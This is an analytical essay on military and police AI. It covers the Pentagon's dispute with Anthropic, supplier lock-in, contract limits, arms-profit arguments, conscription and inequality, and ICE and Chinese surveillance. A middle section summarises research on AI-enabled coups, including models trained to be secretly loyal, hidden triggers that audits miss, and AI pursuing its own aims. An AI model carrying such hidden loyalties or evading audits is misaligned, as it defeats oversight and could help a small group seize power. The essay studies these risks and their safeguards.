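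Anthropic controls how it trains its next model, and this seems to be what worried the judges in Washington. That worry is reasonable, because nobody can fully check what a large model has learned. But the same is true of every other developer's models, so if the Pentagon can't safely depend on Anthropic's good faith, it has a similar problem with the companies that replaced it, even if it finds them more agreeable.

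Anthropic had some bargaining power while the military depended on Claude. Biddle cites a report that US forces kept using it in the war with Iran after Hegseth's ban. Officials also wanted Mythos while government lawyers were defending the blacklisting. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that by September the Commerce Secretary was describing Anthropic and Trump as "in tune", although the Pentagon kept the label. But none of this gave the company a say in how the military fought, and Amodei did not even know whether the military had used Claude in one of the deadliest airstrikes of the war.

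This is a single dispute in a country with an enormous military budget and legal authority over the companies involved. A small country that licenses the same software from abroad has neither that budget nor that authority.

### How an army comes to depend on a supplier

Dependence on a supplier usually begins with security clearance. Vetting Anthropic for secret work took 18 months, and its cloud services needed separate certification. Claude was the first model of its kind on the military's classified networks, so for a time the Pentagon had no cleared alternative. A ministry in that position can't replace its supplier quickly, even if a better product is available on the open market.

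The army then moves data into the supplier's system. Palantir's Maven Smart System holds information from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web. An analyst may have linked thousands of these records, for example by matching a vehicle in a drone video to an address and a phone number. An army can usually export the records, but the links may be in a format that only the original software can use. Rebuilding the links takes time and introduces errors.

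Staff then build habits around the system, and commanders start to plan on the assumption that it will be there. The contracts that Biddle obtained add to this reliance. All four of the July 2025 agreements provide for the company and the military to exchange information, and the companies also help to train military users. OpenAI's agreement of 27 February lets it place its engineers with combat commands. That is probably the quickest way to get the software working, but an army that relies on the supplier's engineers has less reason to develop its own.

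These steps create a switching cost. If a rival's product is worth *d* more to the army than its current one, and switching would cost *S*, the existing supplier can charge up to *S* − *d* more than the rival before the army would do better to switch. For example, suppose the two systems are equally good, the rival charges $100 million, and moving the data, retraining staff and getting new clearances would cost $40 million. The existing supplier can then charge up to $140 million. If the rival's product were worth $30 million more to the army, that limit would fall to $110 million.

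A supplier can also use this margin to get concessions other than money, such as limits on how the army uses the product or an exemption from outside inspection. Anthropic asked for limits on use, and the Pentagon decided it would rather pay to switch suppliers.

Replacing Claude was relatively easy because it was one component of a larger system. Palantir kept Maven running and connected it to other companies' models, work that Michael says was finished months before the rest of the migration. Palantir would be much harder to replace. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers funded Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform and the military pays for a licence to use it. Palantir quickly took over the original Maven contract after Google withdrew in 2018, but the same change would be far more disruptive today, after years of accumulated data and training.

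The claim that companies gain power over the state therefore fits platform and cloud service owners better than model developers. It is hard to know whether Palantir has used its position to get better terms, since most negotiations are secret.

Toh and Mullins trace the problem to the late 1970s, when the US government began contracting out more of its weapons development and lost much of its own expertise. They want the government to rebuild that expertise, especially in managing data, while still buying commercial software. This would cost more at first, but it would make the threat to leave a supplier more believable, so it could pay for itself even if the army never switched suppliers.

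### What the contracts allow and who can enforce them

Limits on how an army uses AI matter only if someone can interpret and enforce them independently. Judged by what the companies and the courts have made public, the main contracts compare as follows:

| Company | Limits on use | Who interprets them | What the company can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the ban | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Both parties to the contract, and courts if they disagree | It cannot see how the military uses Claude or switch it off, so it would have to learn of a breach some other way |
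| OpenAI | According to the company, no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions | Unclear; Biddle concludes that any use the government considers legal is allowed | Unclear; the Pentagon blacked out the whole section on oversight |
| Google and xAI | None known for classified work | The Pentagon, if the contracts follow its "any lawful use" policy | The released paperwork has no section on oversight like OpenAI's |

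The last row is the least certain, because the Pentagon has not released the agreements with Google and xAI for classified networks.

OpenAI and Biddle may both be right about OpenAI's contract. If a contract bans mass surveillance but defines it as surveillance that breaks the law, the company can truthfully say that it obtained a ban, even though the ban forbids only what was already illegal. For example, American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. If an agency used AI to analyse such data on millions of citizens, many people would call that mass surveillance, but a Pentagon lawyer might well call it legal.

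The confusion over the request for "minimal refusal rates" shows how hard it is for outsiders to check contract terms. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with this wording was OpenAI's signed contract, then later said it was not the final version. OpenAI says it rejected the wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. They may be right, but neither has released the full text, which would settle the matter.

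The best argument for "any lawful use" is that voters can remove a president and legislators can change the law, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Michael argues that no single private company should set the rules of the US military. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, told Biddle that it was worrying to give corporations power over decisions that are the duty of states.

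The argument depends on laws that cover the new uses of AI and on officials who can enforce them. Amodei complained that surveillance law has not kept up. If he is right, a company's limits provide some protection that the law does not. They are still a poor substitute for law, because the company can't see most violations and a competitor may offer the same service without the limits.

Official oversight also has weaknesses. Ayoub, writing for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, warns that the Pentagon is adopting new technologies at "breakneck speed". In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to cut its staff from 94 to about 45. The office tests many kinds of weapons, so the effect on AI is hard to isolate, but the cuts are badly timed because testing is the main way a customer learns what an opaque model will do. According to evidence in the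 California case, the Pentagon and cloud companies tested each version of Claude before use, without Anthropic's supervision. With fewer testers, the military will have to rely more on what suppliers tell it. In the 2025 contracts, it already asks the companies to forecast the risks of their own systems.

Congress could demand to see the contracts and withhold money until it sees them. Courts are less likely to help because they can rule on a use of AI only if someone with the right to sue finds out about it, and most people under secret surveillance never find out.

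### Whether competition limits the companies' power

A common reply to worries about corporate power is that the Pentagon now has several suppliers, so none can dictate terms. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any company can fall behind its rivals. Anthropic's removal also helped some smaller firms. Stone (2026) found in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and wealthy investors had suddenly started calling small defence AI companies.

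This reply is persuasive about the models themselves. The Pentagon replaced Claude in months because several companies had comparable products and wanted the work. Competition is weaker in cloud computing. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the new suppliers, but they also own most of the data centres on which other firms run their models. Toh and Mullins report that in some cases the military has become so reliant on one vendor that it has little freedom to move to better or safer systems.

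Competition among AI companies may not last. After the Cold War, American arms makers merged until a handful of firms dominated the industry. The same could happen in AI, where few companies can afford to train a leading model.

Effective competition between AI companies makes each supplier easier to replace, so suppliers can demand less from the government and the government can more easily punish them for refusing requests. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Competition doesn't protect citizens from the state, and it makes them less safe if they have to rely on companies to refuse dangerous requests.

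Companies could try to solve this by agreeing on common limits, but competition law makes it risky for rivals to refuse a customer together. Legislation would avoid that problem because it would bind every supplier and the Pentagon.

### Whether arms profits push states towards war

Critics of the arms trade have long argued that companies that profit from weapons push governments towards war. That argument would apply to AI suppliers only if they earned more from war than from peace and could influence government decisions about war as well as about what to buy.

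A US Senate committee led by Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, conducted the best-known investigation of the idea. Between 1934 and 1936 it held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and members of the du Pont family, whose company had made explosives during the First World War. Many Americans believed that bankers and arms makers had drawn the country into that war. American banks had lent roughly $2.3 billion to Britain and its allies before the United States joined them in 1917, and only about $27 million to Germany.

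The committee found that American arms companies had bribed foreign officials, sold to both sides in disputes and made deals with foreign competitors to divide up markets. Shipbuilders had also paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against naval limits at a 1927 conference in Geneva. The conference failed, but Britain and the United States disagreed so strongly about cruisers that it might well have failed without him.

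The committee did not show that arms makers had caused the war, and in its 1936 report it accepted that the evidence did not show wars starting solely because of them. It did conclude that it was dangerous to leave these companies free to "goad and frighten" nations into military activity, and a majority of its members wanted the government to take over much of the industry. The loans are weak evidence of a motive for war, because Germany had given the United States a more obvious motive by sinking American ships.

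The belief that profits had caused the war still helped win support for the Neutrality Acts of the mid-1930s, which banned arms sales to countries at war. Those laws treated attackers and victims alike and made it harder for the United States to help countries that Germany and Italy threatened.

Later research has looked mostly at votes in Congress. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of campaign donations and legislators' votes. In roughly three quarters of the tests, donations had no significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interest. The paper also noted that defence companies and their staff gave about $13 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the Pentagon spent about $134 billion on procurement. That is about one cent in donations for every $100 of contracts. If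 donations could reliably buy contracts, companies would presumably give far more.

Jobs may influence legislators' votes on defence more than donations do, although the findings conflict. *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* (Lindsay 1990) found that legislators' political views explained their votes on nuclear weapons programmes much better than the economic benefits to their districts did. *The American Warfare State* (Thorpe 2014) argues that legislators support higher military spending when their districts depend heavily on defence work and have few other industries. These findings may be compatible, because a legislator can vote on principle about a controversial missile and still protect a local factory when voting on the overall defence budget.

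These studies probably miss some of the industry's influence, because voting records would not show a company getting what it wants through the wording of a contract or from an official who hopes to work for it later. But voting for a bigger weapons budget is very different from voting for war. The research gives some support to the view that contractors and the places that depend on them keep military spending high, but it provides little evidence about whether they make governments more willing to fight.

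Companies can also make money from military readiness without a war. The makers of American nuclear missiles did so throughout the cold war, although no government ever fired one at an enemy. War can reduce orders for new technology if a government has to spend more on fuel, repairs and soldiers' pay. But war also uses up ammunition and drones, which the army then has to replace.

This reply is only partly reassuring. A company that profits from readiness has a reason to exaggerate threats, because it benefits when voters and officials fear an enemy. That fear can increase the risk of war even if nobody in the company wants one.

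AI suppliers differ in their financial interest in war. The large model developers sell mainly to businesses and the public, and depend on advanced chips that mostly come from Taiwan. A war between the United States and China would probably cost them far more than any military contract could bring in. The same is true of the big asset managers, which own shares across the whole economy. A company that sells mainly to armies has less to lose, and its interest in war depends partly on how it charges. A targeting system sold under a fixed yearly licence brings in the same revenue in peace and war, while one billed by use brings in more as the fighting intensifies.

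Makers of cheap attack drones are the closest modern equivalent of the munitions companies that Nye investigated, because their customers destroy the product by using it. They have the clearest financial interest in a long war, but that doesn't show that they influence the decision to fight.

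## Armies that need fewer people

Citizens can lose power to their rulers as well as to companies, and military AI may cause this by making soldiers less necessary. The argument has three steps:

1. Rulers who need many people to fight must offer them something in return, such as the vote, welfare payments or heavier taxes on the rich.
2. AI reduces the number of people an army needs.
3. Citizens therefore lose bargaining power, and rulers can take more for themselves.

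The conclusion depends on how much of citizens' bargaining power comes from military service. A ruler who no longer needs people as soldiers may still need them as workers, taxpayers and voters.

The most that soldiers can demand each year, in pay, rights and public spending together, is roughly the number of soldiers the ruler needs multiplied by the yearly cost of getting one soldier's work done some other way. Suppose a ruler needs 500,000 soldiers, and replacing each with machines would cost $200,000 a year. Together, the soldiers can demand up to $100 billion a year. If AI cuts the number needed to 100,000 and the cost of replacing each to $50,000, the limit falls to $5 billion. But AI could also make the remaining soldiers harder to replace. If replacing each of those 100,000 would cost $1 million, the limit stays at $100 billion, but 100,000 specialists would share it instead of 500,000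 conscripts.

### Why armies grew and then shrank

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski made the classic argument that inequality should be lower where a state uses a larger share of its population in war, because its rulers depend on more people. Andreski called this share the military participation ratio. He added that inequality also depends on how easily armed people can suppress unarmed ones, which varies with the weapons of the time.

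Andreski supported this with cases from ancient Greece and Rome to China and Japan. History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* calls the work a promising foundation for others, but a survey of cases can't separate the effects of military service from those of other differences between the societies.

The economist Massimiliano Onorato and the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage later measured what made armies large. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. In years when these countries were at war, the averages were:

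| Century | Size of armed forces | Share of population serving |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2.8 million | 3.4% |

They attribute the rise of mass armies to the railway. Earlier armies lived largely off the land they crossed, so an army of millions would have starved. Trains could feed an army that size, which gave governments a reason to conscript everybody. Until the late nineteenth century, men with money could usually avoid service, often by paying for a substitute.

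Onorato and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between countries, such as geography. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, armies were on average 2 million larger, and the share of the population serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. They found no similar jump after the French Revolution, to which many historians trace the mass army. After 1970, when cruise missiles became effective, the share serving fell by 2 percentage points, roughly to its level before the railway.

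The railway result could be misleading if governments that wanted big armies built more railways. Onorato and colleagues answer this with research showing that governments expecting war tended to nationalise railways but, with a few exceptions, did not build more.

They have no such answer for missiles, and the great powers fought few wars after 1970. Their results are also similar when they use nuclear weapons in place of cruise missiles. This matters because AI could make weapons more precise but does not deter invasion as a nuclear arsenal does. In Britain, the only country with a long enough unbroken record for a separate test, the late break came in 1954, well before modern cruise missiles. The evidence that technology created mass armies is therefore stronger than the evidence that precise weapons ended them.

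### What conscripts got in return

The best evidence that mass armies benefited ordinary people comes from taxes. Scheve and Stasavage (2015), in *Taxing the Rich*, tracked the top rate of income tax in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. According to *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of their 2016 book, the average top rate in countries that mobilised for the First World War rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920. In the other countries it rose from 10% to 17%, a rise 52 percentage points smaller. Over the whole period, mass mobilisation raised the top rate by about 15 to 17 percentage points.

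Scheve and Stasavage tried to rule out other causes. Giving all men the vote had no clear effect on top tax rates in their data. The countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most, so a need for money can't explain the pattern by itself. Taxes also rose more on high incomes than on low ones. Between 1913 and 1918, the total tax burden on a British income of £10,000 rose from 8% to 42.5%, while on £100 it rose from 5.4% to 9.9%.

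Their own explanation is that if the state forces young men to risk their lives, voters expect it, in fairness, to demand a sacrifice from the rich too. Canada's finance minister rejected an income tax in April 1917, but the government announced conscription in May and proposed the tax in July. In British parliamentary debates, under 6% of the fairness arguments about income tax before the war were that taxes should compensate for unequal treatment by the state, compared with 62% during it.

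Hemel suggests that the poor won higher taxes on the rich because they had the stronger bargaining position, whatever politicians said about fairness. Armies needed soldiers, and most of them came from the poor and the middle class. The argument about AI relies on this explanation. If the taxes came from a concern for fairness, a government that fights with machines loses one reason to tax the rich, but voters may find another. Better arguments won't make up for lost bargaining power if that was what led to the taxes.

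Neither version explains why high taxes lasted so long. The top American income tax rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70% just as the United States was sending more troops to Vietnam. Inertia or war debts may explain some of this, but soldiers' bargaining power can't have been the only cause.

Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to stop it. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* presents evidence that countries with badly damaged capital raised these taxes much less, because they needed investment to rebuild. Scheve and Stasavage had earlier concluded that destruction made little difference, since Britain and the United States raised them as sharply as France.

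The main source on income is the historian Walter Scheidel, who argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that mass warfare is one of the few forces that have ever reduced inequality sharply. In his VoxEU column *Inequality*, he reports that the richest 1% lost on average almost a third of their share of income in a dozen countries that took part in the Second World War. The loss was a quarter in the United States, a third in Britain, half in France and two thirds in Japan.

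These falls are much larger than any effect of military budgets on inequality, but conscription explains only part of them. France lost two thirds of its capital stock, and Japan lost 80% of its merchant ships. Governments also controlled rents, wages and dividends. The share of the richest also fell in Sweden, Switzerland, Spain, Portugal and Ireland, which did not fight. Global Policy's *Can Mass Mobilization Wars Increase Income Inequality?* adds that some of the levelling was impoverishment, because elites can't keep their incomes when the economy collapses. Scheidel describes how these causes worked together but does not estimate the effect of conscription alone.

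### Mass armies without rights, and rights without mass armies

Dictatorships have raised some of the largest armies in history without giving their soldiers any say in government. Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany both conscripted millions. During the Cold War, communist states kept unusually large forces even where they had little prospect of attacking anyone. *Marxists* (1985), an article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, gives the example of Mongolia, which had about 21 soldiers for every 1,000 people.

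Scheve and Stasavage's data also weakly support this. Using two methods, they estimated that mass mobilisation raised top tax rates in countries without competitive elections by 1.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 10.6 points. In countries with competitive elections, the estimates were about 24 and 16 points, respectively. So conscripts seem to gain more where they can already vote. This is consistent with Andreski's theory, in which a huge army under harsh discipline can still be unable to bargain.

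A dictator may also pay soldiers in cash without giving up any power. Russia has recruited for its war in Ukraine mainly by offering very large signing bonuses, and in 2024 the federal government doubled its share to 400,000 roubles. The money has gone disproportionately to men from poor regions. This supports the claim that rulers compensate the soldiers they need, but not the idea that the compensation includes political rights.

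Several democracies have ended conscription and remained democratic. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960, the United States in 1973, and France, Spain and Italy around 2000. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has since been among the most stable democracies in Latin America. Elections, courts and the state's dependence on its people's work can evidently protect rights without a mass army.

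Costa Rica, however, is a poor model for a state with military AI. Its presidents need no soldiers, but they also have no army they could use to threaten anyone. A president with an automated army would need few soldiers and still have plenty of force. No democracy that ended conscription has been in that position, because volunteer soldiers can disobey.

The growth of inequality since the 1970s seems at first to support the argument. Mass armies shrank, top tax rates fell, and the gap between the rich and everyone else widened, most of all in the United States. Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* quotes Scheve as expecting that future wars will rely more on drones and professional soldiers, and that very high top tax rates are therefore unlikely to return.

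The dates fit less well elsewhere. British inequality did not rise sharply until about two decades after the last call-up. Swedish inequality had been rising since the 1980s, but Sweden kept conscription until 2010. Weaker trade unions, new technology and changes in tax policy are at least equally plausible causes. The end of the draft may have removed one support for equality, but it is unlikely to explain most of the rise in inequality.

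Before AI arrived, citizens had already lost most of what they could gain by being needed as soldiers, so any further loss from AI would be small. About 1.3 million Americans, or 0.4% of the population, are on active duty. If AI replaced half of them, the share of the population that the state relies on to fight would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

### Whether AI replaces soldiers

The war in Ukraine is the best test of the second step, because both sides use far more drones than any earlier army did. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment. Small groups of soldiers now hold stretches of front that would once have needed many more, partly because drones make it deadly to gather in large numbers. Ground robots carry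 supplies and evacuate some of the wounded.

Ukraine is nevertheless short of soldiers. It lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in 2024. In January 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for about 2 million people who had avoided mobilisation. The army still needs people to occupy trenches and to launch, steer, arm and repair drones.

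This shortage shows that a country can adopt drones faster than almost any other and still depend on its citizens' willingness to fight. Drones may still save manpower, since without them Ukraine might have needed a much larger army or lost more ground. Most of these drones need a human pilot, so they are weak evidence about fully autonomous weapons, which could remove that job.

Other European governments expect to need more people. Lithuania, Sweden, Latvia and Croatia have brought back conscription since 2015. Germany introduced a new form of military service in January 2026, voluntary for now, and wants to increase its active force from about 180,000 to about 260,000 by the mid-2030s. These governments are also buying drones and AI, so their planners evidently treat machines as an addition to soldiers.

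The savings are clearer in offices. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System had matched the targeting work of roughly 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure of 20 comes from exercises, in which nobody was attacking the staff or their networks, so the saving in a war would probably be smaller, though even a fraction of it would be large.

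The second step is therefore mostly false for armies as a whole today, and partly true for the staff who find and approve targets. AI is improving quickly enough that this could change within a few years. But moving supplies, repairing vehicles and holding a building full of hostile people are physical tasks, and better software does not necessarily make robots cheap or reliable enough to do them.

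### Soldiers who refuse

Even a few people can limit a ruler who can't act without them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, builds on this idea to explain how a small group could use AI to take over a state. Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, about the paper in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, starting with how people stage coups without AI.

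Anyone who seizes power illegally has so far needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders, and most citizens to comply. In a simple model, if a plot needs *n* units and each independently obeys with probability *q*, the chance that none refuses is *qⁿ*. With ten units that are each 80% likely to obey, that chance is about 11%. If AI lets the plotters manage with two, it rises to 64%.

In practice, whether a unit obeys or refuses depends partly on what it expects other units to do. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, argues that soldiers mainly try to join whichever side they expect to win, to avoid shooting at each other. Early refusals or early obedience can therefore spread. An automated force could change these expectations before it did any fighting, because soldiers who believed the machines would obey the plotters would have less reason to resist.

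South Korea provides a recent example of soldiers refusing orders. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Commanders later testified that Yoon had told them to drag legislators out and that they had not done it. The legislators voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later said that resistance by citizens and the passive conduct of soldiers and police had made that vote possible.

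Soldiers who refuse orders often fail to prevent violence. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership replaced him, and his former troops took a leading part in the crackdown, in which the army killed hundreds of people or more. Human soldiers are an unreliable check on leaders, so the added risk of replacing them with machines depends on how much less reliable the machines would be.

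Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove the check. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone with access to a model's training could also make it secretly loyal to one person, so that it served the army normally until that person gave an order. Finally, a small group could have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

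The first of these needs no technical trick, because an AI system built to do what its legal owner says will also do so in a coup, unless someone has designed it to refuse. The Pentagon's interest in models that rarely refuse therefore matters beyond its dispute with the companies. A low refusal rate is useful when a model would otherwise wrongly reject a lawful request for information about explosives, but it could also remove an obstacle to an unlawful order.

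The effect on conflict could be larger than on inequality. Rulers who doubt that their troops will fire on a crowd have a reason to negotiate with it. Machines that reliably obey would let them order a massacre without first persuading or replacing soldiers who might refuse.

### Safeguards and their limits

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers and governments to ban the use of AI for coups, and to build the ban into the systems. They argue that military AI should follow the law even when a superior orders it not to. They also say an army should buy from several independent suppliers, so that systems sharing one hidden loyalty can't control the whole force, and that no small group should be able to command most of its AI systems. They want outsiders to audit models for secret loyalties, and developers to share their most powerful capabilities with legislators, courts and other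 bodies that could resist a coup.

A rule that machines must obey the law is hardest to apply when it matters most. In Seoul, an elected president, Yoon, gave the order under an emergency power in the constitution, and the Constitutional Court took four months to remove him from office. A machine would have had minutes to decide whether to obey. It could refer doubtful orders to several people in different institutions and wait for their answer. That seems safer than having it interpret the constitution, but an army may not accept the delay in a war. An enemy could also cause such delays by feeding the system false evidence that its orders were illegal.

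Buying from several suppliers helps less if all their models run on one company's platform, as they do within Maven. Audits also miss a hidden instruction unless the tester happens to trigger it or has tools that reveal it. Both measures still make a plot harder, because plotters would have to corrupt several systems or deceive several testers.

Critics can reasonably call the threat remote, because no known army can hold a capital city with machines alone. People still fuel, repair and guard the machines, and they could refuse to work. But governments sign long contracts and build whole command systems around them, so it would be far easier to design in limits on control now than to add them once a ruler benefits from not having them.

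Replacing generals with AI is also dangerous for the plotters, who have to trust systems that they can't fully understand and that may pursue aims of their own. A cautious dictator might keep human soldiers for that reason, but a desperate one might replace them anyway.

Automation could prevent some coups. Soldiers carry out most coups, and about half of the several hundred attempts since 1950 succeeded. If a force of machines obeyed only lawful orders and several institutions controlled it jointly, a general planning a coup would have fewer troops to lead. But if one person controlled the same machines, generals would be unable to rebel against that person and conscripts would no longer be able to hinder him by refusing orders. The risk therefore depends heavily on who can give the machines orders and who can block those orders.

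## AI in policing and surveillance

The evidence that AI can replace people is stronger for police forces than for armies. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying face recognition, and that more of the recruits worked at desks. Surveillance used to take many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants for a country of 16 million. A government that can do similar work with cameras and a few analysts depends on far fewer people who might warn a neighbour or, like the soldiers in Seoul, refuse an order.

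### What the police buy

Most public-security deals include some mix of face recognition, merged databases, predictive tools and drones. Face recognition compares a face in a picture with stored photographs. It lets police identify people in a crowd, even weeks later from recorded video, so protesters can no longer count on remaining anonymous.

Facial recognition also makes mistakes, and it wrongly flags more people when police search larger crowds. Suppose police scan a million faces for 100 wanted people, and the software finds 99 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent people. It would then flag about 1,000 innocent people, who would make up more than nine in ten of everyone flagged.

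Merged databases contain information that people gave to different agencies for different reasons, such as getting medical care or registering a car. Each record reveals little, but together they can show where a person lives and works, and with whom. Drones let police follow a march or watch a district for hours without sending officers in. Some can also carry weapons such as tear gas, which Israeli forces have dropped from drones since 2018.

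Predictive policing software ranks places or people by predicted crime. Mohler and co-authors (2015) tested one such tool in Los Angeles and found that patrols guided by its forecasts cut crime by about 7%, though some of the researchers had a stake in the company that sold it. Lum and Isaac's *To Predict and Serve?* (2016) applied the same kind of software to drug records from Oakland, California. It would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Extra patrols then record more crime, and those records go into the next forecast. In Chicago, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) studied a list of people whom an algorithm had linked to gun violence. Being on the list did not make people less likely to be shot, but police arrested them for shootings more often.

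The strongest argument for these systems is that they prevent ordinary crime, which does the most harm in poor neighbourhoods. Piza and co-authors (2019) reviewed 40 years of research on surveillance cameras and found that crime fell by about 13% where police installed them. The reduction was mainly in car crime and other property crime, and the cameras had no clear effect on violence.

### Palantir and American immigration enforcement

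US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has bought software from Palantir for more than a decade. AFSC (2026), a Quaker organisation that campaigns against such contracts, puts their combined value at more than $287 million since 2011. Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025) describes one of them, a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, a platform meant to give ICE a nearly live view of people leaving the country on their own. In February 2026 ICE's parent department, Homeland Security, signed a purchase agreement with Palantir worth up to $1 billion.

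A related tool, ELITE, fills a map with people whom ICE might deport and opens a file on each one. 404 Media's article *ELITE* made the tool public in January 2026, drawing on internal ICE material and an official's testimony. The tool also scores how likely an address is to be current. According to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, the score uses data from several government agencies, including the health department.

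Homeland Security describes ELITE as software that puts addresses into a standard form, so it does not class the tool as "high impact" AI, which would bring stricter rules. But *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) points out that officers have said under oath that they used it to find "target rich" areas, where many people were likely to have some connection to immigration. The tool lets officers start with a neighbourhood and look for people to arrest, where they would once have started with a name and looked for the address.

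In October 2025, according to an Oregon court case, officers stopped a van carrying a woman to work, smashed its window, pulled her out and scanned her face. IBTimes UK reports that the scan returned two different names, and that agents detained her and about 35 other people that day. The judge found that ICE had arrested "an extraordinary number of Oregonians" that month with little regard for the law. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that court findings and testimony linked both the map and the face scans to street arrests.

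Data that agencies have merged are hard to separate again. In December 2025 a federal judge allowed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to give ICE certain details about immigrants without lawful status. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Medicaid officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally, and that ICE passed it to Palantir. ICE was supposed to delete the file, but Medicaid later sent it again by mistake, and a search in July found that half a dozen ICE users still had the original. An ICE official conceded that the agency could not be sure it had found every copy. Palantir told NPR that the data had been purged.

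Software bought for use on one group can also be used on others. Court filings unsealed in autumn 2026 state that federal agents in Maine tracked people observing ICE operations and stored information about them in a database built by Palantir (Wired, quoted in Political Wire, *ICE Has Been Dumping Protester Photos Into a Database*, 2026). A lawyer for protesters said this infringes First Amendment rights, which include free speech (Chen, *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors*, 2026). Storing photographs and addresses doesn't require a leading language model, so a refusal like Anthropic's over mass domestic surveillance would have done little to prevent it.

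Supporters of ICE can reply that elected politicians passed the immigration laws, and that accurate addresses should mean fewer raids on the wrong homes. They can add that the number of arrests depends more on government policy than on software, since ICE deported people in large numbers before ELITE existed. But this defence holds only if someone outside ICE can check how it uses the tool. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, found that ICE let recruits use ELITE before they had passed background checks, and that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues also found no public record that the agencies had signed a formal data-matching agreement, or that ICE had told people about the matching and let them correct mistakes.

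The case is good evidence that an AI-driven deal can increase political inequality in a democracy, because the deal shifts power from immigrants and protesters to an agency that few outsiders can inspect. The case doesn't show how many of the arrests would have happened without the deal.

### Protest and face recognition in China

Beraja and colleagues have the best data on how surveillance affects protest. They took 9,267 reports of unrest (protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts) in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news articles. They searched nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts and found about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from face-recognition companies.

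Police buy AI where they expect trouble, and local police bought more of it in the quarter after unrest rose. A simple comparison of places with more and less AI can't show whether it reduces unrest, and would make face recognition look useless or even harmful.

Beraja and colleagues got round this with the weather, which affects whether people gather but which police can't control. On a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may keep people at home in one city while they march in another. An algorithm chose the combinations of weather and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. Beraja and colleagues used these predictions in two ways:

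- **From unrest to purchases.** They tested whether unrest that the weather had helped to cause also led to purchases. It did, and the estimated effect was larger than in the simple comparison.
- **From purchases to unrest.** They compared how strongly places with more and less face recognition reacted to the same kind of weather.

Where the police had an average amount of AI, weather one standard deviation more favorable to protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more AI, the same change in weather raised unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. Where they had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by more than half. Cameras alone did not change this effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies.

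The result for purchases is better supported than the result for later unrest, because the second depends on how much AI a city already owns, which isn't close to random as the weather is. Cities that bought a lot of face recognition may also have adopted other methods of control that the study doesn't measure. The checks on non-police AI, past unrest and police hiring make this less likely but don't rule it out. The size of the effect on purchases is uncertain because the estimate changes with how the data are randomly split. The main estimate is 0.38, but the median over 100 splits was 0.24.

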